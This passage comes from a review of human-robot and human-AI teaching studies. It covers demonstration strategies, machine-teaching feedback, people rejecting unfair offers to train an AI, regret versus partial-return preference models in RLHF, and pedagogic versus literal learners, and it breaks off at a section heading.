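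For each skill, more people succeeded in the video group than in the others. Only one person in the video group had to call for help, compared with four in the tutorial group and eight in the group with only the manual. The video and tutorial groups spent about the same amount of time on their materials, but everyone finished the video and only two people finished the tutorial. Most people in the tutorial group never reached the section near the end that introduced the undo command, and the video group used that command more than twice as often.

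This is useful evidence about how to deliver instructions, but it has little to do with inferring goals, because the robot moved through the saved poses in order. The video explained how to operate the robot, and a person who had learned every command might still have chosen a demonstration that works only when the bottle is in exactly the same place.

Moorman, Singh and colleagues studied this second problem in *Investigating Strategies Enabling Novice Users to Teach Plannable Hierarchical Tasks to Robots*. They asked people to teach a robot arm to mix soil for plants from pots of sand, manure and lime. Recording the whole recipe as one movement teaches the robot only that recipe. If people instead record "scoop sand and pour it into the bowl" as a separate piece, the robot can combine such pieces into new recipes, but it will scoop at the old spot and pour nothing if someone moves the sand.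 The best solution is to record scooping and pouring separately, each with its own starting condition and intended result, so that the robot can find the sand before it scoops.

Moorman and colleagues tested this on ten soil tasks, seven of which no one had demonstrated. The robot completed three tasks when people had demonstrated whole recipes, seven when they had recorded each scoop and pour together as one piece, and all ten when they had recorded scooping and pouring separately.

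Without instructions, only ten of the 28 participants divided the task. The researchers then gave them written instructions that explained the idea with an example about cooking eggs and warned that the robot couldn't touch two objects in one movement. Afterwards, 24 of the 28 divided the task, but only seven did it finely enough for the robot to handle the pots being moved. Most participants had understood that they should divide the task, but not where the robot needed it divided.

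In a second experiment with 24 people, an expert's video about parts of the same soil task got everyone to divide the task correctly. A video about a similar task and a demonstration of what had gone wrong were less effective. However, participants always saw the expert's video last, after they had taught the robot twice, so practice may explain part of its effect.

Moorman and colleagues recognised this problem and tested the effect of practice directly. Another 28 people taught the robot four household tasks, including packing a lunch and setting a table, and watched a video of the best division after finishing each one. Their scores rose sharply from the first task to the second, before they had seen any expert advice about the second. People who did the soil task second or fourth scored about as well on it as the earlier group did after watching the expert's soil video, while the result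 for those who did it third was inconclusive. With only seven people in each position, these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that a few worked examples can teach a principle that people then apply to a new task. This would be useful because a manufacturer can't film an expert for every chore people might want to teach a robot.

### Practising with the right answer on the screen

In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024) of King's College London tried to train teachers more directly, by showing them the correct demonstration next to their own. They ran two experiments with 32 people each, one with a simulated robot arm and one with a real arm. Participants taught the arm to move to a point from anywhere within reach. The computer picked a few positions, and at each one the participant drew an arrow for what the arm should do there.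 In the trained group, a second arrow then showed the ideal answer. After eight rounds, participants taught the same skill without the second arrow, and then a new skill, moving to a line instead of a point.

The study's main figures are average improvements of 78.83 per cent on the trained skill and 63.69 per cent on the new one, measured as the fall in the distance between the settings the robot learned and the ideal settings. The first figure matches the average of two results from the last round of training, when the ideal arrows still appeared after each demonstration. The table separates results with this help from those without it, and adds results from a later study by the same group.

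| Study | End of training, answers still shown | Trained skill, no answers | New skill, no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, simulated arm | 69% | 51% | 50% |
| Zhu and colleagues, real arm | 88% | Improved, no percentage given | 77% |
| Sun and colleagues, numerical rewards | Not reported | 89% | 70%, not statistically significant |

People retained much of what they had learned, but with the simulated arm the lasting improvement was about half, not almost four fifths. The untrained group improved little or not at all, even though they too had watched the robot carry out what it had learned after each phase. Seeing the result of a poor lesson was therefore not enough for them to work out what to change.

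The trained group mostly learned how long to draw the arrows. Beginners pointed in roughly the right direction but drew arrows that were far too long, and the untrained group went on adjusting the direction. With the real arm, the ideal arrow covered a fifth of the remaining distance to the point in one skill and to the line in the other, so participants who had learned that proportion in training could reuse it unchanged. This is transfer, but it is much narrower than going from packing a lunch to mixing soil, and it doesn't show that the training would help with a skill that needs a different proportion.

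Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, extended the method to numerical rewards. Twenty people used a slider to score eight combinations of a robot arm's position and movement, and the robot learned how to act from the scores. Half of the people had been trained with a blue bar that showed the ideal reward.

The ideal rewards were far from obvious. The rule subtracted a hundredth of the squared starting distance to the target, in millimetres, and a hundredth of the squared length of the movement. Suppose the arm is 50 millimetres from the target and moves 30 millimetres straight towards it. The reward is −25 for the distance and −9 for the movement, or −34. If the arm moves 30 millimetres in the opposite direction, the reward is also −34. The robot can still learn to approach the target, because it also counts later rewards, which are worse after moving away. But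 most people would surely give the movement towards the target a better score. In one training example, the arm reached the target in a single large movement, and the blue bar showed −100, the lowest reward of all, because the rule penalised large movements.

After the training, the robot's path deviated 89 per cent less from the ideal one on the trained skill. On the unseen skill, which was again to reach a line, the trained group's scores came 64 per cent closer to the ideal ones, a statistically significant change. The robot's path on this skill improved by 70 per cent, but with ten people in the group this could easily have been chance (p = 0.27). Sun and colleagues suggest that several ways of moving earn the same total reward on this skill, so better scores don't always lead to the expected path. Their claim that training improves the learning of unseen skills is therefore well supported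 for people's scores but only weakly for the robot's path.

Ten more people were trained to draw the actions instead of scoring them. Robots that learned from actions were more accurate over periods of up to 2.8 seconds for the point and 0.7 seconds for the line, but those that learned from rewards did better over longer periods.

### Robots that choose the next demonstration

A robot can also guide its teacher without any instructions, by choosing the situations for which it requests demonstrations. Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, built a robot that requests easy demonstrations first. If the task is to push a cube around an obstacle to a goal, the robot first requests a demonstration that starts close to the goal, then gradually moves the starting position back. They hoped that people would learn this order and use it later,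 when the robot was no longer making requests.

Twenty-six people tried it in a simulation. Half taught this robot, and the other half taught one that requested demonstrations wherever it was most uncertain. Everyone first gave ten demonstrations from starting positions they chose, then ten that the robot requested, then ten more that they chose. Finally, they taught a new task with a second obstacle.

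People who taught the easy-to-hard robot spent less than half as much time on the requested demonstrations as the other group and made a median of 5 failed attempts, compared with 11. Seven of the 13 said they later copied the robot's strategy and chose increasingly difficult positions. In the other group, five said they had changed their strategy, often without knowing why the robot had asked for help where it did, and only one had recognised what it was doing. People may therefore learn more about teaching from a robot whose requests make sense to them than from one that requests whichever demonstration is most useful to it at the moment.

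The effect on the robots' learning is harder to judge. After the requests ended, the easy-to-hard robot learned to succeed 90 per cent of the time from the demonstrations its teachers chose, while the other robot's median success rate was zero. On the new task the medians were 45 per cent and zero. However, the two robots used different learning algorithms, and the easy-to-hard algorithm was much better to begin with. When both algorithms received demonstrations from the same expert on the first task, it reached 100 per cent and the other about 40. Much of the gap between the groups could therefore come from the algorithms rather than the teachers.

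Comparing each group with its own earlier results avoids some of this problem. The median improvement was 15 percentage points for the easy-to-hard group and zero for the other. But if a robot rarely succeeds, its results are unlikely to reveal that its teacher has improved. Also, no group went without requests, so some of the 15 points may be due to practice with the joystick. Training the same algorithm on both groups' demonstrations would be a simple way to separate better teaching from better learning.

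### What the experimenters already knew

In all of these trials, the experimenters chose what people should teach so that they could measure how much of it the machine learned. The trials therefore show that people can learn to teach a known target more accurately, but not that guidance helps a machine learn what somebody wants when nobody has written it down.

This limit affects some kinds of guidance more than others. The procedure for angry faces contains nothing about anger, and a teacher could use the same steps for any other concept of that form. But the blue bar in the study by Sun and colleagues contained the answer. Suppose a participant wanted the arm to move quickly and so gave high scores to large movements. Training would have taught this person to give them low scores, and Sun and colleagues would have counted the change as an improvement. If the robot was supposed to learn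 the person's own wishes, the change would have distorted what it learned.

Zhu and colleagues reasonably defend their method by proposing to train people on simple skills with a known solution and then rely on them to apply the lesson to skills without one. So far, however, the new skills have also had known solutions, very similar to those used in training. A proper test would use a task on which people disagree about the right result. The researchers would first have to find out what each participant wanted, for example by asking them to judge many finished results, and then check whether guidance brought the robot closer to that person's judgements.

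Even guidance that doesn't contain the answer requires the teacher to know something. The second step of the face procedure is to switch every feature that doesn't matter, so the teacher must know which features do. In the experiment, the screen highlighted the features that mattered in blue. Outside the experiment, this step might help people discover what they think. Suppose a teacher's idea of an angry face also depends on the size of the eyes, but they have never noticed this. When they switch the eyes along with the other features they think are irrelevant, they may see that the face no longer looks angry. Nobody in the experiment could make this kind of discovery, because the software automatically gave every face the correct label.

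The experimenters also knew how the machine learned. The face procedure guarantees success for a robot that can learn only rules of the form "this feature and that feature". Suppose the teacher thinks a face is angry when it has the right eyebrows and mouth, or when its eyes are narrowed. The same four examples may still leave the robot with a single rule. It will then have no uncertainty about the rule, yet misclassify some of the faces with narrowed eyes. A large, unselected set of faces would be more likely to include one that contradicts the rule. Good guidance is efficient because it leaves out examples the algorithm shouldn't need, some of which might have exposed a mistake in the designer's assumptions.

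Without a known target, teachers would have to judge from the machine's behaviour whether their lessons were working. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots and found reasons to doubt that teachers can do this. In several of these studies, as in the one by Vollmer and colleagues, people adjusted their demonstrations to a robot that only appeared to be learning. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, untrained participants watched a robot that was actually learning from them, but this didn't help them much.

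### Questions written to fool a model

Advice to choose difficult examples can also make the resulting data worse for some purposes. The best-known test of this used language models. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned workers to write questions about passages of text either in the usual way or while seeing a model's answers and trying to write questions it would get wrong. The second approach resembles the advice to choose borderline examples, except that the border is the limit of one particular model's ability.

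The researchers then trained new models on the two sets of questions. Models trained on the questions meant to fool a model usually did better than those trained on ordinary questions when tested on other questions meant to fool a model, but they did worse on a varied collection of question sets from other sources. The researchers assigned instructions to workers at random, so these differences can't be the result of better or worse workers choosing one of the tasks.

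Near-misses did improve the recognition of ordinary handwriting in the experiment with the letter alpha, but those programs started with no examples and had to find the boundary of a single category from a handful of drawings. A question-answering model learns from thousands of questions, and part of what it learns is which kinds of question are common. If the writers all search for the weaknesses of one model, their questions may be a poor sample of what people ordinarily ask. That would explain why the models improved on the unusual questions and got worse on the rest, though the study doesn't establish that this is the reason.

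The models of 2021 were far weaker than those of 2026, so the size of these effects is now mainly of historical interest. The result also depended on how the researchers collected the data. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2022) repeated the process for 20 rounds on a different task, deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. They updated the model between rounds, so the writers had to keep looking for new weaknesses. Models trained on these examples made 26 per cent fewer errors on a test set prepared by experts than models trained on ordinary examples. The study used only a small set of passages, so it is weak evidence about performance on other kinds of text. But it suggests that telling writers to fool a model does less harm, and may do some good, when the model keeps changing and the writers can't keep exploiting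 the same weakness.

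## Experiments where people teach by choosing or comparing

People can also train a machine without demonstrating anything, by accepting or refusing an offer or by picking the better of two results. A single choice can't include loops or exaggerated movements, but people may still choose differently when they know that a machine is learning from them, and researchers can teach them to choose differently.

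### Turning down money to train an AI

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested the effect of this knowledge with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. People often reject offers below about 30 per cent of the total, although a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer.

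In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half from an AI and half from other people. Of these participants, 110 read that their responses would train an AI, which they would meet in a later session. In every round, they also saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder about the training. The other 103 read nothing about training and saw no webcam.

The people training the AI rejected more of the $1 to $3 offers. The paper presents the rates only in charts, but its test statistics imply a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The groups did not differ reliably on offers of $4 to $6, and whether an offer came from an AI or a person made no reliable difference.

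Self-interest could explain this result. The experimenters paid 5 per cent of what a participant earned in one randomly chosen round. If each amount came up equally often, rejecting every offer below $4 cost a participant five cents on average. The later session paid 15 per cent, so an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 would earn the participant an extra 45 cents in the round that counted.

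The second experiment separated the two motives by telling 107 people that other participants would meet the AI but they never would. Another 127 expected to meet it themselves, and 101 did not know about any training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the third group, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and did not differ reliably from each other. They also rejected more of the $4 offers, which the researchers had classed as fair. People were evidently willing to give up money without expecting to profit from the AI, but the amounts were so small that the result is weak evidence of what they would do with more at stake.

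They may have hoped that other participants would return the favour. But TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research, describes a further version in which nobody in the study would meet the AI, and the results were very similar. This makes self-interest and returned favours less likely explanations, but it also makes people's aims less clear, since the AI would have had no chance to treat any of them unfairly. The webcam may simply have made them feel watched.

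### Habit, intuition and reading the notice

In 2024, Treiman and colleagues reported five experiments with the same game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to the WashU article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People again held out for fairer offers when they were training an AI. The researchers then invited them to play again and told them that their responses would no longer train anything, but those who had trained the AI before still held out for fairer offers.

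Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit. People may also have remembered what they did the first time and wanted to be consistent. Either way, researchers who want to know how people behave when not teaching should measure that before asking them to train a machine, because measuring it afterwards could give the wrong baseline.

The researchers did not ask participants about their motives. Kool suggested in the WashU article that participants may not have been thinking about the future at all, and the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. In the earlier design, careful planning and a gut reaction against unfairness could both lead to rejection, so the researchers couldn't tell them apart from the choices alone.

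Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, changed the AI's role to test whether people rely on intuition or deliberation when they train it. In three experiments, some participants were told that they were training an AI to respond to proposals that they or other participants would make later. A participant who wants to maximise their earnings should accept low offers, because accepting earns money immediately and teaches the AI to accept the low offers they will make later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation. The result is good evidence that participants weren't maximising their earnings, but weaker evidence that they weren't deliberating, because a person can also reject an unfair offer after thinking carefully about what is right.

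Knowing about the training may not be enough to change behaviour. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), some participants could choose whether to let an AI learn from their responses and whether to read how it would use them. Most agreed to the training, and most chose not to read the information. Those who agreed without reading it responded much like people who did not know about any training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. Because participants chose whether to read, those who did may already have cared more about fairness. In a second experiment, longer and brief notices led to similar reading times and similar changes in behaviour.

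If this pattern holds elsewhere, data from people who all agreed to the same training will mix deliberate teaching with usual behavior. Most participants in this study didn't read the information, so a learner that assumed they were all teaching would probably be wrong about most of them.

### The person's preference or the rule for the AI

Suppose a person who is offered $3 out of $10 accepts 60 per cent of the time when nobody is learning from them, but only 40 per cent of the time when training an AI. (These rates are invented.) A literal learner uses the softmax rule with a noise of one dollar, and assumes that accepting is worth $3 minus the person's dislike of the unfair split, while rejecting is worth nothing. It infers from the first rate that the dislike is worth $2.59 and the person prefers to accept, but from the second that the dislike is worth $3.41 and the person prefers to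 reject.

The right figure depends on what the AI is for. An AI that will handle small private deals for this person should use the first figure, because the second would make it turn down money the person would have taken. If the AI will propose splits to strangers, the second may come closer to what the person wants. Someone who rejects $3 to make an AI fairer is expressing a wish about how the AI should behave, which they couldn't express when no AI was learning from them.

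The person in this example cares both about how much money they get and about how an AI will treat people. The literal learner accounts for both with a single quantity, dislike of unfair splits. A pedagogic learner could separate them, but only with information about how much people will give up to teach. The simplest solution would be to collect some choices that aren't used for training and to ask people directly what rule they want the AI to follow.

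Asking would also help because the same choices can teach an AI different rules. In the first two papers, participants responded to offers, but the AI would make them, so it couldn't just copy their behaviour. An AI built to keep as much as possible would use the rejections to find the lowest offer people accept, whereas one built to make fair offers might treat the rejections as judgements of what is fair. The 2023 participants had no information about how the AI would learn, so they couldn't have known which lesson they were teaching.

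People also disagree about what is fair, and some don't want a fair machine. Treiman and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Users deliberately taught it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. So designers who want a machine to learn the rule people are teaching must also decide whose rules to accept.

### Two ways of comparing the same paths

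A person comparing two results may also be answering a different question from the one the algorithm assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem by changing the people instead of the algorithm. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means learning a reward function from such comparisons and then training a machine to score well on it.

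Their example is a driving game in which a vehicle loses one point for every move, gains one for collecting a coin, and gains 50 for reaching a goal, which ends the game. Suppose the goal is four moves away in one direction and a coin is three moves away in the other. Path A takes three moves to the coin and stops there. Path B takes three moves towards the goal and stops one move short.

The partial-return preference model assumes that people compare the points scored along each path. The regret model assumes that they compare how far each path falls short of the best possible play:

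partial return = sum of the rewards along the path

regret = best total possible from the start − (partial return + best total still possible from where the path ends)

From the start, the best total is 50 − 4 = 46. The two paths then compare as follows:

| Path | Partial return | Best total still possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, to the coin | −2 | 43 | 5 |
| B, towards the goal | −3 | 49 | 0 |

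Two people who both want to score as many points as possible can prefer different paths. Under the softmax rule with a noise of 1, a person who judges by partial return prefers path A 73 per cent of the time, because it has scored one more point. A person who judges by regret prefers path B more than 99 per cent of the time.

A learner with the wrong model misinterprets the choice. Suppose the person picks path B based on regret, but the learner assumes the choice was based on partial return. Both paths have three moves, so their points differ only because of the coin. The learner therefore concludes that collecting coins is probably bad.

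Most algorithms assume that people choose by partial return. But without training, people seem to choose by something closer to regret, as earlier research found and the untrained groups in this study confirmed. The difference matters mainly for tasks with several steps. The two preference models are largely the same when people compare single answers from a language model, as in most current RLHF.

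### Showing, training and rewording

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to make people's comparisons better match a chosen model. Participants first learned the rules of a larger version of the game by driving a delivery van around a grid, where hitting a sheep lost 50 points and ended the game. They then compared pairs of short paths on a new map. The learning algorithm received only these comparisons, not the points.

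The researchers separately measured conformity, or how well the chosen model predicted people's comparisons, and the quality of the learned reward function. To measure that quality, they split each group's comparisons into smaller sets, learned a reward function from each set, and worked out the best way to drive under it. They then counted how often this driving was near-optimal, meaning it achieved more than 90 per cent of the possible improvement over random moves.

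The first intervention displayed the relevant quantity next to each path. One group of 39 people saw the partial return, another of 43 saw the regret, and 42 people saw neither. Nobody told participants to use the numbers. This method can't work in practice, because computing the numbers requires the reward function that the algorithm is supposed to learn, but it tested whether people's comparisons could be influenced at all.

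The second intervention was training, with ten people in each group. The partial-return group learned to calculate the "score so far" and practised on 18 pairs of paths, 12 of them with feedback. The researchers also told them not to choose a path just because the van looked likely to score more later. The regret group learned to choose by the "biggest possible final score". When both paths start in the same place and chance plays no part, this is equivalent to choosing the path with less regret. A follow-up gave new participants the same training, then had them compare paths in a spaceship game with different points.

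The third intervention changed only the question. Nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?", nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and nine answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The second question was meant to elicit preferences based on partial return, and the third was meant to elicit preferences based on regret.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons that a noise-free version of the chosen model predicted correctly, and how the learned reward functions compared with those from the control group:

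| Intervention | Chosen model | Control group | Influenced group | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
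| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Rewording | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Rewording | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

Showing people the quantity raised their conformity to either model, and so did training them in the same game. Rewording raised conformity reliably only for partial return. The judgements in the last column come from reading graphs, without a statistical test.

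The groups that saw the quantities also compared a different mix of paths from the control group. About 46 per cent of the partial-return group's pairs and 41 per cent of the regret group's included a path that ended the game early, against 21 per cent of the control group's. The researchers had added such pairs because learning from partial returns requires them, so some of the improvement in the learned reward may be due to the pairs and not the display. The later experiments avoided this problem by giving every group the same pairs, 450 in the rewording experiment and 500 in the others.

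However, those experiments had very few participants. Ten people made about 500 comparisons, and the statistical tests count each one separately, so one or two unusual people could have had a large effect. The researchers also excluded many participants for misunderstanding the game or for preferring a path that hit a sheep. In the training experiment, they removed nine of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups, but only one of 11 from the regret group. Learning to calculate regret may have helped people understand the game itself.

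A further experiment added tunnels that took the van to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. In this setting, regret differs from a third model, change in expected return, which also credits a path for where the van ended up by chance. For example, someone judging by change in expected return prefers buying a winning lottery ticket to buying a losing one, but someone judging by regret considers both equally bad decisions. With ten people per group, neither of two reworded questions reliably made people's choices fit its intended model better. The question meant to elicit change in expected return, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", reliably moved people's choices towards regret instead, which suggests that designers can't assume people will interpret a question as intended.

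### When conformity and reward quality come apart

Training people to use partial return made their comparisons fit that model much better, yet the algorithm learned comparatively poor reward functions from them. The partial return model seems to be the main cause. Suppose the algorithm adds two points to the reward for every move, so that a move earns one point instead of losing one. The total for any three-move path then rises by six, so comparisons between two three-move paths stay the same and the algorithm cannot distinguish the two reward functions. But the best way to drive changes, because a van that earns a point per move should keep driving and never reach the goal.

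Paths of different lengths can resolve this ambiguity. If one path reaches the goal after two moves, the added points raise its total by only four. In the training experiment, the researchers had generated most of the paths from random moves, and they suspected that too few pairs included a useful difference in length. They therefore added 50 pairs in which one path reached the goal early, with artificial answers that followed partial return perfectly. Near-optimal driving then became more common for every group. This supports their explanation, but the added answers were computed from the true reward function.

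The partial-return algorithm learned well even from people trained to use regret, despite assuming the wrong model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that in this case it learns to score each move by how much worse it is than the best one available. Picking the move with the best score leads to good driving on that map. But the scores depend on where the goal is, so they might not work on another map, whereas the true reward function would.

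In the spaceship game, partial-return training carried over to people's comparisons, but regret training did not. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. On a seven-point scale where 7 meant very difficult, the regret group rated staying focused at 2.4, reliably higher than the partial-return group's 1.2 but still towards the easy end. The regret group also rated their ability to work out the quantity lower, at 4.6 compared with 6.0. Another likely reason is that the control group already agreed with regret 73 per cent of the time, which left less room for improvement.

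Even so, the regret-trained group's comparisons led to better reward functions in the new game than the control group's did. The same happened when the researchers reworded the question to elicit regret. This is possible in principle because conformity counts every comparison equally, while some comparisons may matter much more than others for finding the right reward. With nine or ten people per group, it could also be chance. Either way, conformity can rise while the reward function gets worse, so a designer who wants to know whether an instruction improves what a machine learns has to test the learned reward function.

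The paper's conclusion that all the training interventions produced more aligned reward functions is too strong, because its results for partial-return training in the original game suggest the opposite.

### Changing a preference or changing its expression

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their interventions change only how people express their reward functions, not the reward functions themselves. If so, the method avoids the objection that it alters people's preferences to suit the machine, when the machine should be learning those preferences. Written labelling instructions at AI companies also raise the question of whether they change people's preferences or only how people express them.

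Several features of the experiments support the claim. The researchers taught everyone the same points, tested whether they had understood them, and excluded those who hadn't. Regret also predicted the partial-return group's comparisons less well than the control group's, which would be surprising if the training had simply improved people's understanding of the points. The evidence from the regret group is less clear, because its comparisons also fit partial return slightly better than the control group's did. This and the low number of exclusions suggest that regret training may also have taught people something about the game.

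The participants' opinions also support the claim. After the training, they rated how often they agreed that the path with the higher taught score was better, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average rating was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return, so the partial-return group had evidently learned to apply a rule without fully accepting it.

They may have been calculating scores rather than expressing preferences. During the main task, the researchers asked this group which path had the highest score so far, while the control group chose the path they preferred. A person can answer the first question correctly without wanting the van to take that path, so it is easy to believe that the training left their wishes unchanged. But this also means that some of the increase in conformity came from asking for a calculation. People could do that calculation because the researchers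 had told them what every object was worth, whereas someone comparing two pieces of advice has no such list of points.

The experiments also gave the interventions little opportunity to change a real preference, because participants had no strong prior views on matters such as how many points a van should lose for driving on brick. The researchers didn't check afterwards whether people's values had changed. Other studies give some reason to check. In the ultimatum game, people who had trained an AI kept rejecting offers after the training ended. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* describes a version of the game in which people responded to offers for themselves, then on behalf of another player, then for themselves again. When the other player disliked unequal splits, people became more likely to reject such splits for themselves, even splits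 that favoured them.

Comparisons alone don't always show whether a person's preferences have changed or only their way of expressing them. Suppose a person prefers path B, which heads for the goal, before training and path A, which collects the coin, afterwards. They may want the same things as before but now judge paths by the score so far. Or they may still judge paths by regret but now value the coin at, say, seven points instead of one. If the coin can be collected only once, path A then leads to a best total of 47 and path B to 46, so they would also prefer path A. The researchers can reject the second explanation because they set the coin's value at one point and checked that people knew it. When nobody knows the true reward function, the same answer fits both explanations, and the percentages for conformity can't be calculated.

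Having people drive the van themselves before and after the training could help show whether it changed what they value or only how they compare paths. Someone who had only changed how they compare paths would still head straight for the goal, while someone who had come to value the coin at seven points would fetch it first. A researcher could see this difference without knowing the true value of anything. However, training could also change how people drive, and the drivers would have to believe that nobody was using their routes to teach a machine.

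## Tests of learners that assume they are being taught

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit what a learner assumes. Designers can instead build a learner that expects people to teach. In theory, such a learner does best with people who teach and worst with people who don't. Milli and Dragan tested this on the tile paths that Ho and colleagues had recorded from players and teachers.

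### The pedagogic learner with real teachers

Both learners started by assigning equal probability to the eight possible reward functions, updated those probabilities after every step of a path, and then guessed the most probable function. The literal learner assumed a slightly noisy player, while the pedagogic learner assumed one who also values teaching. The pedagogic learner's settings came from earlier work, where they were chosen to produce paths resembling those of the same people, so the test favored the pedagogic learner.

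The pedagogic learner was the least accurate with the players, as the theorem predicts. It was also slightly less accurate than the literal learner with the people who were trying to teach. That difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that a literal learner is better for teachers. But the only reason to accept a pedagogic learner's mistakes about players is that it should be more accurate with teachers, and in this test it was not.

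Milli and Dragan then replaced the human teachers with simulated ones that followed the two models exactly. This time the pedagogic learner did best with pedagogic teachers, as the theory implies. The problem therefore came from some difference between the real teachers and the simulated ones.

### Teachers who don't always teach

The pedagogic model describes the teachers as a group fairly well. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, compared it with a model that leaves teaching out. The pedagogic model fitted the teachers' paths significantly better for seven of the eight reward functions, but it fitted the players' paths significantly better for only one.

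Milli and Dragan checked which model fitted each individual better. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the people who were just playing, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of those who were supposed to be teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70 per cent taught and the others simply played, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell by about ten points to 90 per cent, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

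They also tried a model in which each person switches between teaching and playing from step to step. The best fit for the whole group had people teaching on half of their steps. Even a model with 1 per cent of one kind of step and 99 per cent of the other fitted far better than either pure model, because a single step that a pure model considers very unlikely can ruin its fit. If a pure model gives a step a probability of one in a million, mixing in 1 per cent of a model that gives it a probability of one half raises the step's probability to about one in 200.

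The estimates for individuals fell roughly into two clusters, so people differed a good deal in how much they taught. This variation lowered the pedagogic learner's performance more than the mixing of teaching and non-teaching steps did. The learner still reached 97 per cent when every simulated teacher taught on half of their steps, but only 90 per cent when each had the share estimated for a real person. A likely reason is that someone who teaches half of the time still leaves a few clear signals in every path, whereas the learner may misread the whole path of someone who never teaches.

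The people in this experiment could teach only by demonstrating. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) sorted people's intuitive ways of teaching a robot into five clusters: judging what it did, correcting its attempt, demonstrating, explaining the goal, and standing back to watch. If people could teach however they liked, a learner that expects one style would have to cope with all five.

Milli and Dragan acknowledge that variation between people explains only part of the result. In simulation, the pedagogic learner still outperformed the literal one at 90 per cent, but it didn't with real teachers. People must therefore depart from the model in other ways, which nobody has identified. Milli and Dragan consider this the best reason to prefer the literal learner, since it performed better when people departed from the model in ways its designers had not anticipated.

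### Predicting behaviour and inferring the goal

An obvious fix is to give the learner a better model of its teachers. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, criticise robots that assume everyone uses the same strategy and propose that the robot infer how each user teaches. Milli and Dragan tried something similar by giving the pedagogic learner the mixed model, which predicted the teachers' steps much better, but the learner's guesses about the reward function did not improve.

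They give a small example of how this can happen. Suppose a learner must tell goal A from goal B by watching which of three actions a person takes. The table shows nine observations and the probabilities that two models assign to each action.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed under goal A | 2 times | once | never |
| Observed under goal B | never | 2 times | 4 times |
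| Model 1, goal A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, goal B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, goal A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 2, goal B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

To score a model's predictions, multiply the probabilities it gave to the nine actions that people actually took:

model 1: (2/3)^6 × (1/3)^3 = 0.0033

model 2: (2/3)^4 × (1/3)^5 = 0.0008

Model 1 predicts the behaviour four times as well. To score the inferences, multiply the beliefs that the learner would place on the true goal after each action, starting from even odds. Actions 1 and 3 give the goal away under both models, so only the three cases of action 2 matter. Under model 1, action 2 is equally likely for both goals, and the learner's belief stays at one half. Under model 2, the learner gives B a probability of 2/3, which is right twice and wrong once:

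model 1: 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125

model 2: 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.148

Model 2 therefore infers the goal better. (The published proof contains an extra factor of 2/3 in the last line, a slip that would reverse the result.)

Model 1 loses in this example even though it matches the observed frequencies exactly. The learner starts with even odds, although B was the goal in six of the nine cases, and model 2's error about action 2 happens to offset this mismatch. A learner that started with a belief of 2/3 in B would score 0.148 with model 1 and 0.128 with model 2. The mismatch limits what the example can explain, because the tile experiment didn't have one. Each of its eight reward functions came up equally often, and the learner assumed they would.

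The general point still holds because every real model of people is imperfect. A model's predictive score combines how well it predicts actions overall, whatever the goal, with how well it distinguishes between goals. In the example, model 1 is 4.7 times as good at the first and 0.84 times as good at the second, which multiply to give the factor of four. A model of the tile teachers could likewise make better predictions by capturing how much people wander in general. That improvement would make it describe people better but wouldn't help determine whether orange is safe.

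Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that one can construct tiny deviations in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. More hopefully, they also identify assumptions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. This is compatible with Milli and Dragan's result, because a better model lowers the upper bound on the reward error, but the error itself can still rise within that bound.

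### Where expecting a teacher has helped

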